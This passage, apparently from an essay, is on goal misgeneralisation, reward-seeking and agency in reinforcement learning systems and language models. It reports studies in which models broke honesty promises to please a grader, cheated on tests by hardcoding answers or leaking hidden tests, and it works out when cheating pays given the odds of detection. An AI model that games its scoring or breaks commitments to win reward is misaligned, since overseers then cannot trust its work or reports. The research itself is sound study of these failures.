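The critics' case is stronger when an agent is trained on varied tasks. Clearing rubbish, solving mazes and writing sonnets have little in common except that each is scored, so paying attention to the scoring can help an agent with all of them. Turner is right that reinforcement learning does not produce reward seekers by definition, but whether it produces them in practice depends on the system and its training.

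### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

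Unlike the office robot's reward, this one matched what the designers wanted. They wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for nothing else. But "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same actions throughout training. The agent's behaviour in the new levels also fit other goals, such as reaching the wall at the end, so the researchers needed further tests to favour "go right".

Under their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, an agent counts as goal-directed if assuming that it pursues some reward from a range of possible rewards predicts its behaviour in the new setting better than assuming that it is a mechanism with no goal. This avoids the triviality problem only if the range gives little weight to reward functions that reward an agent for whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann say observers cannot avoid assumptions of this kind.

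In other experiments, agents learned different substitutes for the intended goal. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it had no use for the extra keys and collecting them delayed its reward.

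More varied training makes this failure less likely. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that generalised correctly even though the coin was always at the right during training. The agent kept learning in the new levels, without any information about reward there.

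The agent that ran past the coin had no evidence that the coin mattered more than the end of the level, but even an evidence-relative standard may not excuse it. An agent that was unsure which of the two had earned its reward would do well to touch the coin on the way to the end, at least when the detour was short and safe. The trained agent usually didn't, because training had never given it a reason to distinguish the two goals, and so it had never learned to allow for both.

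### Language models in bandit problems

A language model may already be able to describe a good strategy before reinforcement learning begins. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models act on the strategies they can describe. They gave bandit problems to three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

With 10 arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms on average and the larger two tried 65 per cent. They settled early on the best arm they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its record, even if that action had produced low rewards. The largest model mostly avoided this error but still explored too little.

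The researchers then asked the largest model to use a standard rule called UCB, which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward. The bonus is larger for arms the agent has tried less. The model had to write out the rule, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87 per cent of its calculations. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried.

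The model clearly failed to act on its own calculation. This is weaker evidence that it failed to pursue a goal of its own, because the instructions supplied both the rule and the aim of maximising reward. But neither ignorance of the rule nor the difficulty of the arithmetic can explain the failure.

Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on the bandit problems. Both lost less reward than before, and the share of arms that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When its record contained few repetitions, it copied the most frequent action in 35 per cent of its choices, down from 70 per cent before training. They conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in detail on the largest model and trained only the smaller ones.

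Adding a reward of 1 for each untried action during training raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 per cent and reduced the loss further. This is an example of the optimal reward problem, since the designers wanted higher payments and got them by also rewarding novelty. All three models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

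If a language model has a goal of its own, its choices should be consistent. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes. Larger models made fewer circular choices, and a single utility function predicted their choices better. However, a forced choice can hide incomplete preferences, because a model with no view on how two careers compare still has to name one. In the same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes to a question's format could change the preferences models expressed.

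*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what models report with what they do. The models rated their motivation for a task before and after attempting it, and the researchers recorded the models' performance, effort and choices between two tasks. Agreement among these measures would be better evidence of a goal than consistent answers to hypothetical questions. It would not be conclusive, since a model could learn from human writing that people work harder at tasks they call interesting.

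### Systematic and random errors

An agent with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, while an agent with no stable goal should fail differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to divide models' errors into bias and variance. They run the same model on the same task at least 30 times and calculate incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance.

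Suppose the right answer is 20. One model always answers 23, and another answers 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is entirely bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's answers average 20, so its error is entirely variance and its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy.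 Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts.

The researchers expect capable systems to fail more like industrial accidents than like agents that steadily pursue the wrong goal. The results support this only in part. Variable results do not show that a system lacks a goal, since a student who gives a different wrong answer each time she attempts a hard problem may still want the right answer every time. Incoherence is also a proportion of the total error, so it can rise while the total falls.

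Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the distance between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the distance between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second distance was negligible in their tasks, which mostly had clear right answers. They worry that where the training objective is wrong, the second distance would dominate as models improve, because a better model would pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

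### Beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the driver test to language models. The researchers change what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They then check whether its behaviour changes to match. Telling the model what the grader rewards would be less reliable, because the model might recognise a test and act accordingly.

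The researchers first tried changing a model's beliefs about one party at a time, but this failed. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. They therefore taught one copy of the model that the grader and another party had opposite preferences, and taught a second copy the reverse. When they tested this method on models trained to please a known party, it identified the right party.

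They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken: grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Promises broken: preferences reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
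| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would show the opposite pattern. The later versions also tended to follow the grader more on 14 sets of programming tasks, where the preferences concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. In a separate experiment, training the model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

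This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes a grader rewards. It does not show how released models behave after safety training, and the researchers could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. It also does not show that the late version of o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on easier forms of cheating and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1 per cent of trials.

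Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion as the o3 results. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between environments that are easier and harder to exploit, and that this distinction grows during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This is better evidence than a model's written reasoning, because whether the reasoning mentions a grader may not show whether the grader influenced the model's behaviour.

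### Exploiting the scorer

How often a model exploits its scoring depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that o3 did so in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 per cent at a broader set. In the research tasks, the model could often see the code that calculated its score. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of attempts. They also cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with the same setup. One way the model cheated was by submitting work that revealed information about hidden tests.

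Whether such behaviour maximises expected reward depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a model earns 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. An honest attempt passes 60 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 0.6. The model can also cheat by storing the expected answers in the program, which earns 1 if no reviewer notices and −1 if one does. If reviewers notice 10 per cent of the time, the expected reward for cheating is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they notice 30 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.4. The optimal policy is to cheat whenever the chance of detection is below 20 per cent.

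A program that only stores the answers is worthless to the designer, even if no one notices. Karwowski (2024) treats this kind of divergence between the reward and the designer's aim as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper compares it to students who raise their marks by cheating. During training, the cheating model acts rationally by its reward, and the designer has made the mistake. Calling the model irrational would assume that it shares her aim.

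The verdict is different after training. A score on one of METR's tests does not normally update the model, so a cheating model gains no reward of the kind it received in training. Cheating can then be rational only relative to a goal the model has acquired, such as getting a high score. If it has no such goal, it is repeating a habit that earned reward in training, much as the CoinRun agent keeps running to the right.

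## Whether reinforcement learning agents act for reasons

A driver who leaves for work at seven because she knows the motorway fills up by eight acts rationally. A driver who leaves at seven only because her clock is an hour fast avoids the same traffic by luck. The optimal policy is a standard for what an agent does, whatever its reasons, so both drivers score the same. An agent that reliably earns the highest reward might therefore act rationally, or it might only behave as a rational agent would.

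People seem to care about this difference. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes the number of steps a simulated robot takes through a maze as a purely behavioural measure, because an observer can count the steps without seeing the robot's program. As the title states, people's judgements also depend on the program.

### Rational means and rational ends

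Reinforcement learning fits an instrumental view of rationality that descends from the philosopher David Hume. On this view, an agent can reason about how to get what it wants, but not about what to want. The reward function represents what the agent wants, and the agent takes it as given.

In a simplified version of an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man cares about pain on every day except Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. A designer could express his preferences as a Markov reward by including the day of the week in the state and giving no penalty for pain on Tuesdays. The expected utility axioms do not rule out these preferences, because they concern the consistency of preferences and not their content. An instrumentalist therefore has to call him rational as long as he plans well.

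On the rival view, being rational means responding to reasons, including reasons about which ends to have. The fact that something will hurt is a reason to avoid it on any day, so the man makes a mistake however well he plans. An agent could respond to reasons about how to achieve its ends without responding to any reasons about which ends to have.

### Learning from consequences

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some reinforcement learning systems respond to reasons about means. He first considers the minimum requirements for being an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beings incapable of intentional action may still have genuine agency.

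Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, begins with Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who defined action as behaviour that thought governs. For Dretske, a system's output is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

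Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, likes the taste and learns to peck at red pellets. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and pecking in that state is rewarded because of the correlation. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets, and even that the bird believes they are there. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but its manufacturer set up that connection, so the thermostat does not act in Dretske's sense.

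Butlin objects that these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it does not pursue anything.

Butlin attributes the difference to how the two kinds of system learn. In supervised learning, which produced AlexNet, the trainer provides the correct answer for each input, and the network's answer doesn't affect which input comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its action affects the situation it faces next. It may have to give up reward now to reach a state that offers more later, as a Q-learner does when it learns to prefer action B in the earlier two-action example.

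Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if it has learned to choose its outputs by a process sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. A Q-learner meets this condition even after its designers switch off learning, because past learning still explains what it does.

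A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied does not meet the condition, since it has learned nothing. Butlin also says that systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents, because pulling a lever leaves the environment unchanged. This is doubtful for the earlier Bayesian planner. It tries the unknown lever to improve its later choices, and although the levers stay the same, its action determines what it finds out.

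The hardest case for Butlin is a network trained by supervised learning to copy what a reinforcement learner does in every state. Butlin denies that this network is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. He reasons that goals, like biological functions, depend on a system's history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and reinforcement learning can give a whole system a goal in a similar way.

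A system's history explains well how it came to have a goal, but is a less convincing test of whether it acts for a reason now. If a copy of the system happened to have exactly the same internal connections as the original, the two would respond to every new fact in the same way.

### Searching ahead

The second part of Butlin's case concerns agents that plan. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. The argument runs as follows:

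1. The agent represents which states its actions lead to and how valuable those states are.
2. Given the agent's goals, facts of this kind count in favour of some actions and against others.
3. The agent uses its representations of these facts to choose what to do.
4. To choose an action because of facts that count in its favour is to act for reasons.

In the two-action example with a discount factor of 0.9, a model-based agent stores the facts that B leads to the second state and that this state gives a reward of 2 at every step. If it learned that the reward had fallen to 0.5, it would calculate that B was now worth 4.5 and switch to A, which is worth 10. The Q-learner stores only the number 18 for B, so it would go on choosing B until it had experienced the lower reward often enough to bring that number below 10.

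*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently, so the Q-learner is not an agent. The disagreement with Butlin is partly about the word "agent", since both accounts treat the ability to model outcomes as an important dividing line.

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks that forward search is not enough for acting for reasons. *Understanding Artificial Agency* points out that the brain also calculates possible outcomes in ways that nobody would call reasoning. For example, a woman who reaches for a glass has a reason to pick it up, but she has no reason of her own for the exact angle of her elbow, even if her motor system selected it by predicting the results of several movements.

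*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) attributes both choices to a single process, planning, which it defines as using a model to simulate the outcomes of future decisions, including whether to get a drink and how to move the arm. It argues against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people first form an intention, which ends their deliberation about what to do, and then work out the means. In a simulation, an agent evaluates ends and means together. This may be a good account of planning, but it does not answer Dung's question, because it does not separate the outcomes that are the woman's reasons from those that only her motor system takes into account.

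Dung's example is less of a problem for a simple artificial planner. The woman's motor calculations seem not to be hers because they are separate from her beliefs and wishes. A planner that consists of a model, a reward function and a search has no such larger mind, so if anything in it has reasons, the whole system does.

### Degrees of agency

Dung's alternative is to describe an agent by its position on five separate scales.

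| Dimension | What it involves | Examples with at least a minimal degree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states and avoiding others | All living things, chess programs |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning what to do | Animals, game-playing reinforcement learners |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone's help | Animals, some robots |
| Planning | Learning that some states are useful for reaching others | Intelligent animals, reinforcement learners |
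| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans, perhaps intelligent animals |

A system can then be more of an agent in one respect than in another. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose a similar scheme with seven capacities. They attribute a low but real degree of agency to a sponge larva because it swims towards light and finds a place to settle, although it has no nervous system and cannot plan.

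For Dung, intentionality requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on them. Beliefs must be separate enough from motives that the same belief can combine with different motives. For example, someone who knows where the biscuits are can use that knowledge to eat them or to hide them from a child. Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based systems might have such beliefs. Reflection is harder because it requires an agent to think about its reasons as reasons, and then accept or reject them.

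Dung presents beliefs and reflection as sufficient for acting for reasons, and leaves open whether both are necessary. Requiring reflection would exclude young children, who surely sometimes do things for reasons. A toddler may drag a chair to the cupboard because the biscuits are on the top shelf, even if she cannot consider whether that is a good reason. Butlin's standard seems right for her, while Dung's describes abilities she will develop later.

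Dung takes the lowest level of goal-directedness from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to protect its queen, a prediction she could not make by following the electric currents in the machine. Dung argues that assuming a pocket calculator has a goal adds nothing, because it does not continually seek or maintain any state.

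On Dennett's view, whether the chess program really wants to protect its queen depends only on whether the patterns in its behaviour make it useful to assume that it does. This removes much of the contrast between acting rationally and behaving as a rational agent would. But an observer who sees the two drivers leave at seven every day can tell them apart only when something changes, such as when the radio reports that the motorway is clear until nine.

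Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. If this means that observers must specify which goals and system boundaries they have in mind, it agrees with the earlier result that behaviour alone cannot determine a goal. Some frames would still be better than others, since they let observers predict much more accurately what a system will do in new situations.

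### When a rat no longer wants the food

Psychologists who study animals have a test that separates agents in this way. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe its first successful use, by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981. The experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
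2. Away from the lever, one group received injections that made them ill after eating pellets, until they ate fewer. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came.

The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. Withholding pellets in the last stage is essential, because a rat that got a pellet by pressing could have learned from that experience that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

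A model-free learner with a single stored value for pressing would fail the test, because that value would fall equally fast in both groups as presses went unrewarded. A model-based learner would combine its model of what the lever does with the new value of the pellets and press less from the start. Adams and Dickinson's result is therefore evidence that the rats acted on what the food was worth to them at the time.

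Rats do not always pass this test. In 1982 Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing passed, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a later experiment in which rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the other rats while no food came, but pressed less than them once pressing produced pellets again. The rats no longer wanted the pellets, but pressing had become a habit that did not depend on wanting them.

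An animal can fail the test without acting from habit. Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill just once after they drank sucrose. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test, apparently because they had to discover that they now disliked it. A model-based learner would fail in the same way if its model still held the old value of sucrose. Other researchers found that rats sometimes responded less even without tasting the food again.

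One explanation comes from the 2005 experiments, in which thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get sucrose. After a single illness, they performed the action closer to the sucrose less often, but the earlier one just as often. Once they had tasted the sucrose again, they performed the earlier action less often. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a more automatic, Pavlovian process influences actions close to the food, while earlier actions depend on the food's value as the animal has experienced it. A simple habit would not produce this pattern, and neither would a simple planner, which would do less of both actions once it had revised the value of sucrose.

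Passing does not prove forward search either. In 1993 Peter Dayan described a learner that stores how often each action leads to each later state, and multiplies these frequencies by the states' current values. It stops pressing as soon as the value of the pellets falls, without simulating anything, but it adapts more slowly when the route changes. For example, an animal might learn that pressing a lever opens a door to a corridor that leads to food, then be put in the corridor and find that it now leads to an empty room. A planner would infer that pressing is useless, but Dayan's learner would keep pressing until it had taken the whole route again, because its stored frequencies still connect the lever with the food.

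### Planning in people

The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw observes in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that the best-known theory of dopamine describes animals as learning sequences of actions without any search. In 2011 he and his colleagues published a task designed to detect search in people. A participant first chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to the first of two rooms 70 per cent of the time and to the second otherwise, and these odds are reversed for symbol B. In each room, the participant chooses again and may win money, and the chances of winning change slowly during the experiment.

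Suppose she chooses A, happens to arrive in the second room and wins. A model-free learner would become more likely to choose A again, because choosing A led to a reward. A model-based learner would become more likely to choose B, because B is more likely to lead to the second room. If she now thinks the second room is worth 0.6 and the first 0.4, B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and A only 0.46.

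A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if they had reached the room by the less common route. Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine the two kinds of learning. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* also treats this sensitivity to the route as evidence that people plan by simulation.

Later work has cast doubt on both halves of the conclusion. In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan showed that a learner without forward search could produce the model-based pattern. It would only need to learn separate values for situations such as "I last won in the second room", where trial and error would teach it that B is usually rewarded. In 2016 Wouter Kool and colleagues found that planning barely increases winnings in the original task, so a participant who doesn't plan may have judged correctly that it isn't worth the effort.

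In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare questioned the evidence for model-free learning. When they explained the task more thoroughly, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. They also showed by simulation that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to combine model-free and model-based learning. The task can still show that people's choices depend on how actions lead to outcomes, but it is weak evidence about how much of ordinary human choice comes from habit.

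### Habits and mere computation

Many human actions would also fail the devaluation test. Someone who has moved offices may still drive to the old one on a Monday morning. If acting for a reason requires being sensitive to the result's current value, she does not drive there for a reason, and neither does a Q-learner act for a reason when it keeps choosing an action after its reward has disappeared.

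This concession is smaller than it seems, because habits save thought and, on Russell and Subramanian's view, a good program may include habits that sometimes lead to the wrong action. The driver can also notice her mistake and turn round. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which long training failed to make people insensitive to devaluation, so people may form rigid habits less easily than rats do. A purely model-free agent has no other way to choose actions, so it can adapt only by experiencing the new results of its action.

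Another objection is that a planner merely computes, and it may seem absurd that two tables of numbers and a procedure for adding them up could have reasons. But this objection would also apply to the brain if a neuroscientist described it in enough detail. Dretske's account is a better reply because it explains how a state can be about something in the world, through a correlation that the system has learned to use.

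The rest of the objection may concern consciousness. Dung assumes that acting for reasons does not require consciousness, and acknowledges that this is controversial. If consciousness is required, no experiment on planning will show that a machine acts for reasons.

### Questioning one's own ends

Even a perfect planner takes its reward as given. People did not choose to enjoy sweetness or dislike pain either, but they can ask whether what they want is worth wanting. Chai and Railton observe that the goals of current AI systems mostly come from outside. A driverless taxi's passenger chooses the destination, and the taxi decides only how to get there. Humans and other animals also form and change their final goals.

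In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that AI researchers have adopted an overly instrumental idea of rationality. Their main example is Stuart Russell's later work. Russell rejects what he calls the standard model, in which a machine optimises an objective its designers have fixed, because the designers, like King Midas, may get exactly what they asked for and regret it. He proposes that a machine should instead pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are.

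Such a machine has a reason to ask its user before acting when it is uncertain what the action is worth to them. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the user, who knows which. If the machine acts at once, the average result is worth 2. If it asks first, the user allows the action only when it is worth 10, so the average is 5. A machine that was certain of the value would gain nothing by asking.

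Wright and Sparks regard this as progress, but they object that the machine still treats what people want as decisive, even though people sometimes want pointless or bad things. They want machines to judge for themselves which ends are good, and claim that a machine is not really intelligent if it fails to do what there is good reason to do.

This is unconvincing as a claim about intelligence, since a brilliant forger is intelligent. Guan's *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* makes a more modest point, using the example of a homeowner who grows rich because prices in his neighbourhood happen to rise. His success doesn't show intelligence, but this is an objection to judging by results, not to taking ends as given. The original claim is stronger as a claim about rationality. The man who ignores pain on Tuesdays does seem to be making a mistake that better planning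 would not correct.

An engineer could probably train a machine to recognise good ends only by rewarding it for doing so, which would give it another objective it had not chosen. Parents who praise a child for being fair also give the child an aim it did not choose. If a child can learn in this way to see why fairness matters, the fact that a machine's concern for good ends came from training does not by itself show that the concern is fake. But a machine that judged ends for itself could also judge badly and resist correction, which is why Russell wants it to defer to people.

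### Responsibility

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada concludes that learning agents cannot be morally responsible because their reward is fixed. Sripada considers an agent that receives a reward for cheese but none for grapes. It may choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is, but if it knows the value of its actions and makes no errors, it can only choose cheese. Similarly, if the reward function favours bad actions over good ones, the agent cannot knowingly and competently do good. It also cannot learn to change the reward function, because the reward determines whether it has learned successfully. Sripada says that, intuitively, such an agent is not responsible for what it does.

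He anticipates several ways of arguing that the agent could still act for reasons. Random choices would only make the agent less predictable. A higher-level reward for choosing among reward functions would itself be fixed. A designer could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is, but another agent might start with a reward for serving its selfish interests, and moral arguments would not persuade it.

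Sripada also considers a comparison with Bayesian learning, in which people with different initial beliefs can come to agree as evidence arrives. If reward functions were like initial beliefs, bad ones might improve with experience. He replies that beliefs correspond to an agent's learned values, while the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which the Bayesian judges beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

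The argument is strongest against an ideal agent that maximises its reward and weaker against trained networks, which may pursue something other than the reward they were trained on. By Sripada's definition, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin acts incompetently, but this assumes that its aim is the reward.

Even for the ideal agent, the conclusion depends on the premise that nobody is responsible unless they could change their most basic aims. Sripada presents his view as independent of Galen Strawson's argument that people must be responsible for their aims before they can be responsible for their actions. Sripada's requirement is weaker, because an agent might be able to change its aims without being responsible for them. But many philosophers would reject it too. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an action even if he could not have done anything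 else, for instance if he did it willingly and whatever prevented him from doing otherwise played no part in his decision.

Sripada's argument concerns whether a learner deserves blame or punishment, but both also have practical purposes. A learner that receives a penalty for dangerous driving will drive more safely, so punishing it can be useful whether or not it deserves punishment.

Sripada says the same conclusion would apply to people if they are reinforcement learners, which he considers an open empirical question. He allows that people learn to find new things rewarding, but on his account the underlying sources of reward stay the same. For example, a boy who enjoys displays of athletic skill and his father's company may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and then feel rewarded when they win.

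Animals don't receive a score from their environment, so their brains must somehow turn sensations such as the taste of an apple into reward. Julia Haas, in her guide to reinforcement learning for philosophers of mind, describes Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield's suggestion that people may also generate reward by measuring their progress towards goals they have set themselves, such as going to graduate school. If people can set these goals by reflecting on what is worthwhile, their reward is not fixed in the way that Sripada's argument requires. He would presumably reply that something fixed must guide the reflection.

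### What written reasoning adds

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can write down why it is about to do something. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training do not affect its later inputs. When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on whole answers, its early sentences become part of its input for later ones, and training strengthens early steps that lead to correct answers. By Butlin's condition, that should be enough for minimal agency.

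Written reasoning may also help a model meet Dung's requirements. A sentence such as "the shop closes at five" can combine with any goal, as a belief should. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that connect a language model to a memory and let it act repeatedly. Some of these agents record what they have observed and what they want in plain-English text files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on a wide range of theories, such agents can have beliefs and desires.

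A sentence in a file is a desire only if it guides what the agent does, and stated reasons do not always match actions. A version of the devaluation test can check whether a stated reason guides the agent's choice. Suppose an agent books an early train and gives the traveller's noon meeting as its reason. Before booking another ticket, it learns that the meeting has moved to the evening. If it still chooses the early train, the meeting was probably not its reason. If it switches to a cheaper afternoon train, and makes similar changes when other facts change, its explanation deserves more trust. Passing this test would not show that the agent understands its reasons as reasons, but Adams and Dickinson's experiment did not require that of rats either.

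A language model can also write about its ends, for example by objecting that a task is pointless or weighing an instruction against the harm it might do. Training gave it the tendency to write such things, much as upbringing gives people their conscience, so the origin of an objection does not settle whether the model is responding to reasons. It matters more whether a good objection changes what the model does, and whether a good reply changes it back. A model that refuses every task containing a certain word is acting out of habit, even if it writes a thoughtful explanation each time.
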